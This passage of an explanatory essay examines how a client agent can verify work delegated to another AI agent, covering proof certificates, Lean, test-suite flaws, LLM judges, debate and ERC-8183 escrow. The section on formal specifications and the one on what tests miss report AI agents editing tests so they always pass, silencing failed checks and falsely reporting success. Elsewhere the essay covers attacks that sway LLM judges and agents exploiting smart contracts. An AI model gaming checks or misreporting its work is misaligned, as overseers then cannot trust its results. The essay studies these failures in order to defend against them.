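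It is hard to tell how much damage the dilemma does in practice. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame it for a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network. But *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) found that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem for rollups, because they had not decentralised the computers that put transactions in order.

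*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system without prizes. After the worker delivers, a public random number determines whether an auditor reruns the job, and a worker caught cheating loses the earnings the system has held back. If the system holds a week's earnings and an audit detects 90% of cheating, about 0.32 audits per worker per day are enough, with a twofold safety margin. That is one job in 6,300 for a worker with 2,000 jobs a day, but nearly one in three for B, with one repair a day.

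Their design depends on how often audits accuse honest workers. Let $p$ now be the chance of an audit, $d$ the chance that it detects cheating, $f$ the chance that it flags honest work, $E$ the earnings held back and $r$ the fee. If cheating on a job can save the worker up to $r$, and an honest worker will tolerate losing a share $\varepsilon$ of its fees to false alarms, the system needs

$$p\,d\,E \ge r \quad\text{and}\quad p\,f\,E \le \varepsilon r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f}{d} \le \varepsilon.$$

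More audits or more money at stake can't make up for an inaccurate test, because both also increase honest workers' losses. If workers tolerate a loss of 1% and audits detect 90% of cheating, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.9%. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit in the Token-DiFR results above, would have to detect all cheating. The verifier can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but it then needs more tokens to detect the same fraud, and a short reply may not contain enough.

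## When can the result itself be checked?

Even a perfect proof of which model wrote the repair doesn't show whether customers still pay twice. Agent A would rather check the result directly, and how well it can depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as a property of each task, high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. The table lists six kinds of task, starting with the easiest to check.

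| Task | Example | How A can check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a short certificate | The largest number that divides both 30 and 42 | Do a little arithmetic | A may have asked the wrong question |
| Formal proof | A theorem in number theory | Run a proof checker | The formal statement may not mean what A thinks |
| Code with a formal specification | A program whose refunds never exceed the charge | Run a program verifier | Anything the specification leaves out |
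| Code with tests | Payment software with 40 tests | Run the tests | Every case outside the tests |
| Factual report | An account of why customers paid twice | Check some of the claims | The other claims, and any omissions |
| Matter of taste | An apology to the customers | Ask the people who have to like it | Other people may disagree |

### Answers that come with a certificate

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Suppose A asks for the largest number that divides both 30 and 42. Agent B answers 6 and adds the numbers 3 and −2. A checks that 6 divides both numbers and that

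$$3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42 = 6.$$

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6, so their greatest common divisor cannot be larger than 6. No wrong answer can pass this check. The answer 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30, and 3 fails because adding and subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to supply certificates of this kind. They call a model $\beta$-self-proving if a fixed checking program $V$ accepts its answers with probability at least $\beta$ on typical inputs. $V$ must also be sound, meaning that on any input it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, even from a prover that knows how $V$ works. The model is then right with probability at least $\beta - s$. A low $\beta$ means that A often gets no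 usable answer, but only $s$ limits how likely $V$ is to accept a wrong one.

Their test task was the one above, with numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary model with 6.3 million parameters got 99.8% of the answers right. A model that had also learned from examples of valid proofs got 98.8% right but could prove only 60.3%. When the examples included intermediate steps, the model got 98.6% right and proved 96.0%, so A would have had to reject a few correct answers for lack of a proof. Amit and colleagues also prove that this kind of training succeeds, but their proof assumes concavity, a mathematical condition that neural networks generally don't satisfy. A's protection doesn't depend on that theorem, because $V$ rejects wrong answers however the model was trained. The main limitation is that somebody has to write a checker for each task, and nobody can write one for "fix the double charging"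 until A says exactly what that means.

It is harder to certify that something does not exist. Suppose A has two switches, x and y, and four rules:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

If some setting obeyed all four rules, B could name it. To show that none does, B can send a two-step proof. If x is off, rules 1 and 2 require y to be both on and off, so x must be on. But if x is on, rules 3 and 4 require y to be both on and off.

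*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses this example to explain how a small program can check such a certificate without searching for anything. Security analyses often depend on a negative answer, such as that no attack path exists, and the programs that produce these answers (solvers) have bugs. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given.

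### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula proposed that programs carry certificates too. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) explains that, under this scheme, an untrusted programmer supplies a proof that the code satisfies the recipient's safety policy. The recipient has to trust only the program that checks the proof.

Suppose A's policy is that a refund is never negative and never more than the charge. B's code sets the refund equal to the charge if the charge is a duplicate, and to zero otherwise. A's software combines the code with the policy and obtains two conditions:

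$$0 \le \text{charge} \le \text{charge}, \qquad 0 \le 0 \le \text{charge}.$$

Both hold because a charge is never negative. In a longer program, B's proof would include the steps for hundreds of such conditions. If somebody later changes the code to refund twice the charge, the first condition becomes 2 × charge ≤ charge. This is false for any positive charge, so no valid proof can exist.

However, a program that never refunds anyone would satisfy the same policy, so a safety policy can rule out certain kinds of harm without showing that B did the job.

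*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes a version for agents. B would attach a short certificate to an action to show that the action obeys an agreed rule. The certificate can be zero-knowledge.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a delegated job

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check. It treats a statement as a type (a kind of data, such as numbers or text) and a proof as an item of that type. Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step much as many ordinary languages reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. A relatively small program called the kernel makes the final check, so it doesn't matter who found the proof or how.

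In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents divided the work on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describes as a tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent could prove one statement while assuming the ones below it, which other agents would prove. This resembles the contract-first decomposition that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, because every piece had an exact test of success.

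The agents wrote several false statements, which other agents usually caught before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one false lemma passed a review before another agent found a counterexample. Such errors can waste effort, but they can't get into the finished proof, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove a false statement.

Anthropic then rebuilt the whole proof as a single project and confirmed that it rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, also accepted it. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, or about 563 core-hours. That is much longer than the 17 seconds for a FlashProve proof, but much shorter than human refereeing. When Andrew Wiles presented the original proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles then spent a year trying to fix it.

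Checking the result also took much less compute than proving the agents' computation would have. The agents produced about six billion tokens. At FlashProve's 111 tokens per second, proving which model wrote them would take about 15,000 GPU-hours and would add no evidence that the theorem is true.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The Lean reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. B might prove something subtly different from what A asked for, or A might have written down the wrong statement.

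A tool called comparator checks for substitutions by B. A writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement and its definitions but no proofs, and B returns a file with the proofs. Comparator builds B's file in an isolated environment, then checks that the statement and every definition behind it match A's, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Without the check on definitions, B could keep the wording of the theorem but change what a symbol means. The manual recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

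A casual look at Lean's output isn't enough to confirm a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents, as a joke, a tiny false proof that received the blue check marks Lean's editor normally uses to indicate success. The proof exploited a text-handling function that produced different results in Lean's logic and in its compiled code. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel wasn't at fault. The proof relied on an extra axiom that treats the compiler's results as correct, which appeared when Trail of Bits printed the list of axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

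Only someone who knows what A wants can notice that A's own statement is wrong. Such errors are fairly easy to notice in Fermat's Last Theorem, which involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If an error makes the statement too strong, someone will usually notice, because nobody can prove the statement. For example, the theorem is false without the word "positive", since $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$. An error that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved.

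Suppose A wants a proof that customers can't overspend, and writes that the balance minus the charge is never below zero. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is therefore true of every program, including one that lets customers spend money they don't have. An auditor would have to know how Lean defines subtraction to notice this. Trying the statement on a program known to be bad also helps. Philipp has reviewing agents search for counterexamples to a specification in this way and adds them to a list of cases that the checker must reject.

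A theorem's name can also overstate what was proved. The Fermat project includes results named after well-known theorems by Ribet and Mazur, but they cover only the special cases its proof needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. A client who ordered a proof of Ribet's theorem and checked only the name would have accepted a proof of a special case.

### Code with a formal specification

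Philipp applies the same division of labour to software. AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a person reviews only the specifications. The agents' working environment then blocks them from changing a specification. This precaution is reasonable because agents sometimes cheat the verifier. Philipp cites a coding agent that silenced failed checks by adding an assumption and then reported success, and a model that learned to assume "false", which makes any statement provable.

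When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules for agents let some attacks through in six places, which Philipp then fixed. A proof may cover only a small part of a program. In one earlier flaw, the proof covered a checker's decisions but not the lines of code that reported them. When a test swapped the two reporting commands, the program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

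### What tests miss

Most software has no formal specification, so clients rely on tests. Tests cover only selected cases and can be wrong even about those. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, is a good example because its makers took unusual care. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems:

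- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the implementation. One test needed a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. In one case they came from a change that had fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

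The audit focused on problems that were difficult for a model, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would still be flawed. If payment depended on such tests, honest workers would sometimes go unpaid for correct repairs.

An agent can also pass tests without the skill they are supposed to measure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered release notes for the real software, including an option that the tests required but the description did not. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions.

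Other agents tamper with the tests. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems in slightly faulty training environments often edit tests so that they always pass. METR's study found that, even without cheating, some repairs that pass are ones maintainers would reject. Passing is therefore stronger evidence if A runs the tests on its own machine and keeps some of them secret until B delivers. Neither precaution helps with cases the tests leave out, such as a customer who buys the same thing twice.

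### Language models as judges

If A has no suitable test, it can ask a language model whether the work is good. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from April 2026 or earlier as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments. In JudgeBench, one of their three benchmarks, the judge compares two answers, one of which is labelled as objectively correct. The judges agreed with the labels 64.5% to 96.4% of the time, so even the best one was wrong in about one case in 28.

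A judge can be consistent and still biased. Two models almost always repeated their verdicts when they saw the same pair of answers again, but they often favoured an answer because of its position. The more biased model, Qwen 3 8B, chose one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each equally often. A client can detect this bias by asking again with the answers swapped. A judge's performance on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at predicting human preferences but twentieth on JudgeBench.

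Text in the submission can also sway the verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and its chance of winning, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler text to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for a small judge and about 0.13 for stronger ones. The two results are compatible. Long answers may have no general advantage, but a worker who controls the text can look for additions that sway a particular judge.

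A panel of judges improves accuracy less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when their mistakes are always the same. For panels made up of one model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that accuracy estimates that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

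Accuracy on a benchmark is also a weaker guarantee than soundness, because it is an average over a fixed set of answers, while soundness covers even the most misleading submission anyone can construct. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3.6% of bad repairs, and each new version gets an independent verdict. If B can submit 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.964^{20}$, or about 52%. A client that relies on a model judge should limit the number of attempts.

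### Reports and debate

B might also write a report on why customers paid twice. A can look up the log entries the report cites, but it may not have time to check every claim or know what B left out. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model challenges the first model's claims in front of a weaker judge. The critic keeps focusing on a doubtful part of the argument until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

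Li and colleagues analyse how much checking this saves. Suppose B claims that most published papers support a certain statistical method, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support the method, so B has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks a paper at random from B's list therefore finds a false entry with probability at least

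$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14.$$

After 16 independent picks, the chance of having missed every false entry is about 1%. But if B lists only 50 of 99 papers, a single false entry could overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, B loses if its argument is that fragile.

Each claim can have its own sub-claims. If the critic has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of choosing a false sub-claim at each of $d$ levels, a single run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and the judge would have to settle 293 small questions for a 99% chance of exposing the false claim. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, the judge would have to settle 970,299 questions to check everything at the lowest level.

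Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without using some knowledge of how human judgments are structured. These results assume that the argument can be split into parts that tolerate some error and that the judge answers every small question correctly.

The first assumption is there because a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes. The second is optimistic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical proof theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while human reviewers make mistakes.

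Debate has helped people somewhat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing. Reading a single adviser's argument for one answer brought no improvement. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

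Debate seems more useful when the judge can check what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. Debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit. For the repair, A could therefore hire one good critic and ask for a specific purchase that B's code handles wrongly. A can run that case itself, whether or not it finds the critic's argument convincing.

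### What A can certify about the repair

A can run tests to confirm that the repair passes C's test for the double charge and all the older ones. With a formal specification, B could also prove that the repair meets it for all possible orders. "No order is charged twice" would be a poor specification, because software that never charges anyone satisfies it. "Every order is charged exactly once" is better, and it also rules out B's faulty rule about identical payments, which would leave a customer's second, genuine order unpaid.

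Such a proof still depends on assumptions about systems outside the software. Suppose the bank takes the money but its confirmation gets lost. A's software then has to resend the request, and the proof rests on the assumption that the bank recognises it as a repeat. If the bank doesn't, the customer pays twice even though the proof is valid.

It may also be unclear what counts as one order. If a customer clicks "buy" twice within a second, the software may create two order numbers and correctly charge each once. The customer probably wanted one item, but somebody buying two concert tickets might do the same. A proof about the code cannot show which of these A had in mind.

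B's explanation of the bug is a factual report, so a critic could check its main claims against the logs. The quality of the apology to customers is a matter of taste. For tasks like that, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to state what they want and give feedback over several rounds. The same approach can improve the specification for the repair. Before B starts, A could show its owner a few cases, such as two clicks a second apart and two identical purchases an hour apart, ask how many charges each should produce, and add the answers to the specification.

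## How does a smart contract decide that a job is finished?

Even after agents A and B agree on a specification for the repair, one of them has to go first. If A pays in advance, B can keep the 10 and deliver nothing, and if B works first, A can take the repair and never pay. Sun and colleagues produced both outcomes with the payment protocol x402. Under its default settings, the service does the work before the transfer is final. The researchers made the transfer fail at the last moment in two tests, and the service did the work unpaid each time. When they put the payment first, the client paid and received nothing in both tests of a failing service.

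The usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done. A smart contract can replace that third party. The computer scientist Nick Szabo described the idea in the 1990s and compared it to a vending machine, which takes coins and hands out goods by fixed rules, without a shopkeeper. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, made the idea practical by letting anyone run a program on it that holds and sends money.

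### An ERC-8183 job, state by state

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow contracts for jobs between agents. Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, developed the standard with the Ethereum Foundation and announced it in March 2026, according to MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce*. Each job has a client, a worker and an evaluator, and the contract identifies them only by their blockchain addresses.

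For the repair, A creates a job with a description, a deadline and the addresses of B and the evaluator. Once A and B agree on a price, A locks 10 in the contract. B does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash. The contract then pays the 10 to B, minus any fees, if the evaluator approves the work, or returns it to A if the evaluator rejects it.

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
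|---|---|---|
| Open | The job exists, but the contract holds no money | A locks the money or cancels |
| Funded | The contract holds the 10 | B submits work, the evaluator rejects the job early, or the deadline passes |
| Submitted | B has declared the work ready | The evaluator approves or rejects it, or the deadline passes |
| Completed | B has the money | Nothing |
| Rejected | A has its money back, or never locked any | Nothing |
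| Expired | A has its money back because the deadline passed | Nothing |

Once A has locked the money, A cannot withdraw it before the deadline. This protects B from a client that changes its mind, but not from an evaluator that does nothing. After the deadline, anyone can trigger A's refund, and B loses the 8 it spent on the work. Because the refund isn't automatic, a late approval still pays B if it reaches the blockchain before the refund request, as Sun and colleagues confirmed in tests.

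A may also name itself as the evaluator. It can then read the repair, reject it, and keep both the code and the 10. The standard has no dispute procedure, so the rejection is final. If somebody else is the evaluator, A can't release the money even when it is happy with the work. A participant in the public discussion of *ERC-8183* questioned this rule, since letting the client pay directly would be faster and more private in the common case where nobody disagrees.

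A client can also attach an extra program, called a hook, that runs before or after each step. A hook might reject workers with a poor reputation score. But a faulty or malicious hook can block the evaluator's approval until the deadline. Hooks can't block refunds, so A would get its money back and B would get nothing. B should check the hook before taking the job.

It is hard to tell how many agents use the ERC-8183 standard. BNB Chain (2026) announced in May that an escrow using it was live on its main blockchain network, but gave no usage figures. OKX says its payment protocol for agents will implement ERC-8183 as the standard takes shape.

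The nearest available count is for ACP, Virtuals' own system for jobs between agents. In December 2026, *Where anyone was rated*, ASPERN's page of blockchain statistics, listed 441,589 jobs and total payments of 170,215 dollars, or about 39 cents per job. The payment total is uncertain, because an October version of the site, *Counterparty check*, put it at 1.0 million dollars for slightly fewer jobs, which is still less than 3 dollars per job. RNWY, a site that publishes trust scores for agents, attributes 45% of ACP jobs to a single address.

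### Flaws in the code

A smart contract runs its code, which may differ from the rules its users have read. For example, the ERC-8183 standard requires A to state the price it expects when it locks the money, and the transaction must fail if the price has changed. The sample contract published with the standard leaves out this check. B could wait until A sends its payment instruction and then raise the price from 10 to 50. If the network processes B's change first, A locks 50, unless A has authorised the contract to take only 10.

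The sample contract also has an administrator, who can raise the platform's fee to as much as 100% while B is working, or replace the program. This allows the administrator to repair mistakes, but A and B have to trust whoever holds the administrator's key. If nobody has such a key, a mistake in the contract is permanent.

The most famous flaw is sending money before recording the payment. Suppose an escrow contract sends A its refund before marking the job as refunded. If the payment triggers a program that A controls, that program can request the refund again before the contract updates its records, and keep doing so until it has taken other clients' money too. In 2016 an attacker used this method, called reentrancy, to take about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency) from an investment fund called The DAO. ERC-8183 requires protection against reentrancy, and the sample contract marks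 the job as finished before it sends any money.

AI agents can now find many such flaws. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, agents examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws and found two that they could exploit. On EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, the best agent exploited just over 70% of a set of known flaws, while GPT-5, released six months earlier, exploited about 32%. Current models are stronger than any of these. Developers can use them to check a contract before release, but attackers can use them too. One escrow contract may hold the money for thousands of small jobs.

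### The oracle problem

Even a contract with flawless code can't find out whether customers are paying twice. The computers that run a blockchain must all reach the same result from the data on the ledger, so a contract can't visit a website or inspect A's software. Someone has to put the relevant fact on the ledger, and the contract has to accept it. This is called the oracle problem, and whoever supplies the fact is the oracle. In ERC-8183 the oracle is the evaluator, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator can approve or reject arbitrarily.

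Sun and colleagues tested how much depends on the evaluator. They ran the ERC-8183 escrow on a private copy of Ethereum, using a task with an exact answer: computing the SHA-256 hash of a document. In 12 cases the submission or the input was wrong. In 16 cases the submission was right, but in half of these the evaluator rejected it or did not respond. They then compared three kinds of evaluator.

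| Evaluator | Wrong results paid | Right results paid |
|---|---|---|
| An address whose owner decides freely | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that recomputes the hash, which only the operator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the worker can start too | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers scripted the bad verdicts, so the first row doesn't measure how often real evaluators err, but it does show that the contract offers no protection when they do. The difference between the other two rows shows that a perfectly accurate check didn't help an honest worker when the operator could decline to run it.

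A worker can also lose its fee for a correct answer in the wrong format. In another test, eight AI models each did eight hashing tasks, and all 64 results were correct. But nine of the answers were not in the required format, so they would have earned nothing. A less strict program that extracted the hash from the surrounding text recovered all nine.

After an approval, the ledger shows who approved which reference and when. These entries could be the same whether the repair was good or bad, so they don't show whether the approval was right.

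### Client, program, model or panel?

ERC-8183 treats all evaluators alike, so the parties can choose one to suit the job. A client that evaluates its own job knows what it wants and charges no fee, but it gains 10 by refusing good work. This arrangement suits parties that expect to work together again, because a cheated worker can decline the next job.

A program has no such motive. In the hashing test, running the check on the blockchain cost between 3 and 21 times as much as an ordinary approval, even though no document was larger than 42 kilobytes. Simulating a day of payments there would not be feasible. B could instead run A's 40 tests elsewhere and send the contract a SNARK showing that they passed. The standard explicitly allows this, but B's faulty rule about identical payments would still go undetected.

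The standard's promoters suggest using an AI model to judge writing, design and other work that has no exact test. Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge answers to 120 ordinary requests. Human raters had scored each answer from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted the 48 answers that scored at least 3 as good and the other 72 as poor. The table shows the results for four related models, from the smallest to the most capable.

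| Model | Poor answers approved, out of 72 | Good answers not approved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The more capable models approved fewer poor answers but also rejected more good ones, so much of the difference may be due to strictness. These are short chat answers, and human ratings are debatable, so the error rates for code repairs could be quite different.

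The researchers then sent the verdicts through the escrow contract, producing 3,840 settlements. Every settlement followed the verdict, whether or not the verdict was correct. When they made the contract's interface more tolerant of badly formatted verdicts, 67 more workers were due a payment, 40 of them for poor answers that the models had wrongly approved.

In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer proposed letting two out of three reviewers settle disputes, because the standard offers no remedy when a single evaluator fails. But Sun and colleagues found that adding members to a panel didn't reliably help. Across panels of one, three, five and seven small models that decided by majority, the median number of poor answers approved stayed between 44 and 45 out of 72. In one pair that had to agree, the second model didn't vote against any of the poor answers that the first had approved.

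Shared mistakes are one likely reason. If any two of $n$ evaluators have errors with correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, three evaluators are worth 1.5 and a hundred are worth just under 2. Sun and colleagues also show that if each evaluator is wrong 20% of the time with that correlation, the majority can be wrong at least 10% of the time, however large the panel.

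Evaluators may also be dishonest. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four attacks on them. B could bribe the evaluator, secretly be the evaluator, flood the pool of candidates with Sybil identities (many identities controlled by one party), or slip in a transaction that assigns a corrupt evaluator before an honest one is assigned. The paper suggests choosing panels of evaluators at random, requiring deposits from them and watching for unusual approval rates. The sample ERC-8183 contract also gives evaluators a reason to approve bad work, because it pays them only if they approve.

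### Acceptance unless somebody objects

Paying an evaluator for every 39-cent job would be wasteful if most of the work is fine, so many systems follow Truebit's rule and accept work unless somebody challenges it. *BNBAgent SDK*, BNB Chain's documentation for its escrow, describes a version for ERC-8183. After B submits the repair, A has a limited time to dispute it. If A doesn't, anyone can trigger the payment to B. If A disputes the work, A gets a refund once enough approved voters reject it.

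Under plain ERC-8183, B loses its fee if nobody acts, but under this arrangement A loses its money. A therefore has to check the repair within the period, which is work the escrow was supposed to spare it. An outside challenger could check instead, but only if the reward covers the cost of checking, which is the verifier's dilemma again.

The documentation describes votes to reject but none to approve. According to the documentation, a disputed job without enough votes expires, and A can then claim a refund. On this description, A could dispute a good repair and get its money back because too few people voted. Paying B when a dispute doesn't get enough votes would protect B better, but B would then also be paid for a bad repair whenever too few people voted.

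For some purchases, a business's ordinary records can serve as evidence of delivery. In the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), an operator watches the seller's booking or order system and releases the money once that system shows delivery. An optional arbiter handles challenges. This is convenient for a hotel room, but the evidence comes from the seller's own system, and a dishonest seller could enter a false record.

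### Juries that earn money by agreeing

When a challenge leads to a vote, the system needs jurors who take it seriously. Some services use game-theoretic consensus, which rewards jurors who vote with the majority or penalises those who don't, and is meant to lead them to the truth. Kleros, one such service, draws jurors in proportion to the money they stake, so splitting one stake among many identities brings no advantage, as Sun and colleagues note.

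However, the rule rewards jurors for predicting the vote. Suppose a juror gains 1 for siding with the majority and loses 1 otherwise, and sees a 70% chance that the majority will accept a repair. Voting to accept earns 0.4 on average and voting to reject loses 0.4, even if the juror has found the bug.

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described how a briber can exploit this. Suppose B's repair is bad, and jurors earn 1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. B promises 1.1 to any juror who votes to accept the repair and ends up in the minority. A smart contract can hold the money, so the jurors know B will pay.

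| A juror's vote | Earnings if most others reject | Earnings if most others accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 1 | 0 |
| Accept, without the bribe | 0 | 1 |
| Accept, with the bribe | 1.1 | 1 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror earns more by voting to accept, no matter how the others vote. If all the jurors reason this way, they all accept, so nobody is in the minority and B pays nothing. With 101 jurors, B has to lock up 55 to make the promise credible, but gets it all back if the plan works. The attack fails if enough jurors care about the truth or about the value of the service they work for.

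The best evidence from a working system comes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. A user proposes the outcome of a bet, and it stands unless another user challenges it. Repeated challenges lead to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, weighted by the number of tokens they hold. Those who vote with the minority pay a penalty. Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts reach a vote, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint. Automatic acceptance therefore settles almost all bets, although people who would lose money from a false outcome have a strong reason to challenge it.

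The Journal found that the ten largest wallets had more than half of the votes in most disputes. In nearly one dispute in five over the past year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The foundation behind UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and a conflict of interest doesn't prove that a vote was wrong. But concentrated voting power makes an attack much easier. In March 2025, a single participant with 25% of the votes settled a $7 million bet in a questionable way, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026).

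Disputes have also become more common. Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports more than 1,150 in the first months of 2026, already above the total for 2025. Some arise because the specification is vague. One bet asked whether the company formerly called MicroStrategy would sell any Bitcoin by May 31. The company sold 32 bitcoins by that date but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. Traders agreed on these facts but disagreed about whether the sale counted. In June, a $345 million bet on peace with Iran got stuck because nobody could agree on what "permanent" meant (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

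Jurors in such cases can at least look up public events. To judge B's repair, they would have to read A's code and work out what A wanted, for a share of a much smaller sum.

BNB Chain seems to have moved away from open token votes. In an earlier announcement, *BNBAgent SDK the first live ERC 8183 implementation for onchain AI agents*, disputes went to UMA, whereas in the current documentation approved voters decide them. That prevents an outsider from buying up votes, but A and B must now trust whoever draws up the list.

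### How large a deposit would keep B honest?

If good evaluation is expensive, a client could use a less reliable check and set a severe penalty for failure. The developer who proposed the panel of three reviewers also suggests that each worker pay a deposit, which goes to the client if the worker fails.

Let $F$ be the fee, $D$ the deposit and $e$ the cost of doing the work properly. Assume that shirking costs nothing and that the evaluator rejects it with probability $p$. An honest worker earns $F - e$. A shirker collects the fee with probability $1-p$ and loses the deposit with probability $p$. Honesty pays if

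$$F - e \ \ge\ (1-p)F - pD, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p(F+D) \ge e.$$

For the repair, $F = 10$ and $e = 8$. If the evaluator catches only 5% of fakes, $0.05 \times (10 + D)$ must be at least 8, so the deposit must be at least 150, or fifteen times the fee. But an honest worker always gets the deposit back and still earns 2.

Now suppose the evaluator also rejects honest work with probability $q = 0.03$. An honest worker then risks the fee and the deposit too, and the condition becomes

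$$(p-q)(F+D) \ge e.$$

The difference between $p$ and $q$ is only 0.02, so the deposit must rise to 390. At that level, an honest worker spends 8 on the work and loses $0.03 \times 400 = 12$ on average through mistaken rejections. With a fee of 10, its average net loss is 10 per job, so it turns the job down. If A lowers the deposit back to 150, honest workers still lose 2.80 on average while shirkers earn 2, so only shirkers would accept the job.

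No other deposit solves the problem. For honesty to pay better than shirking and also be worth doing at all, the evaluator must satisfy

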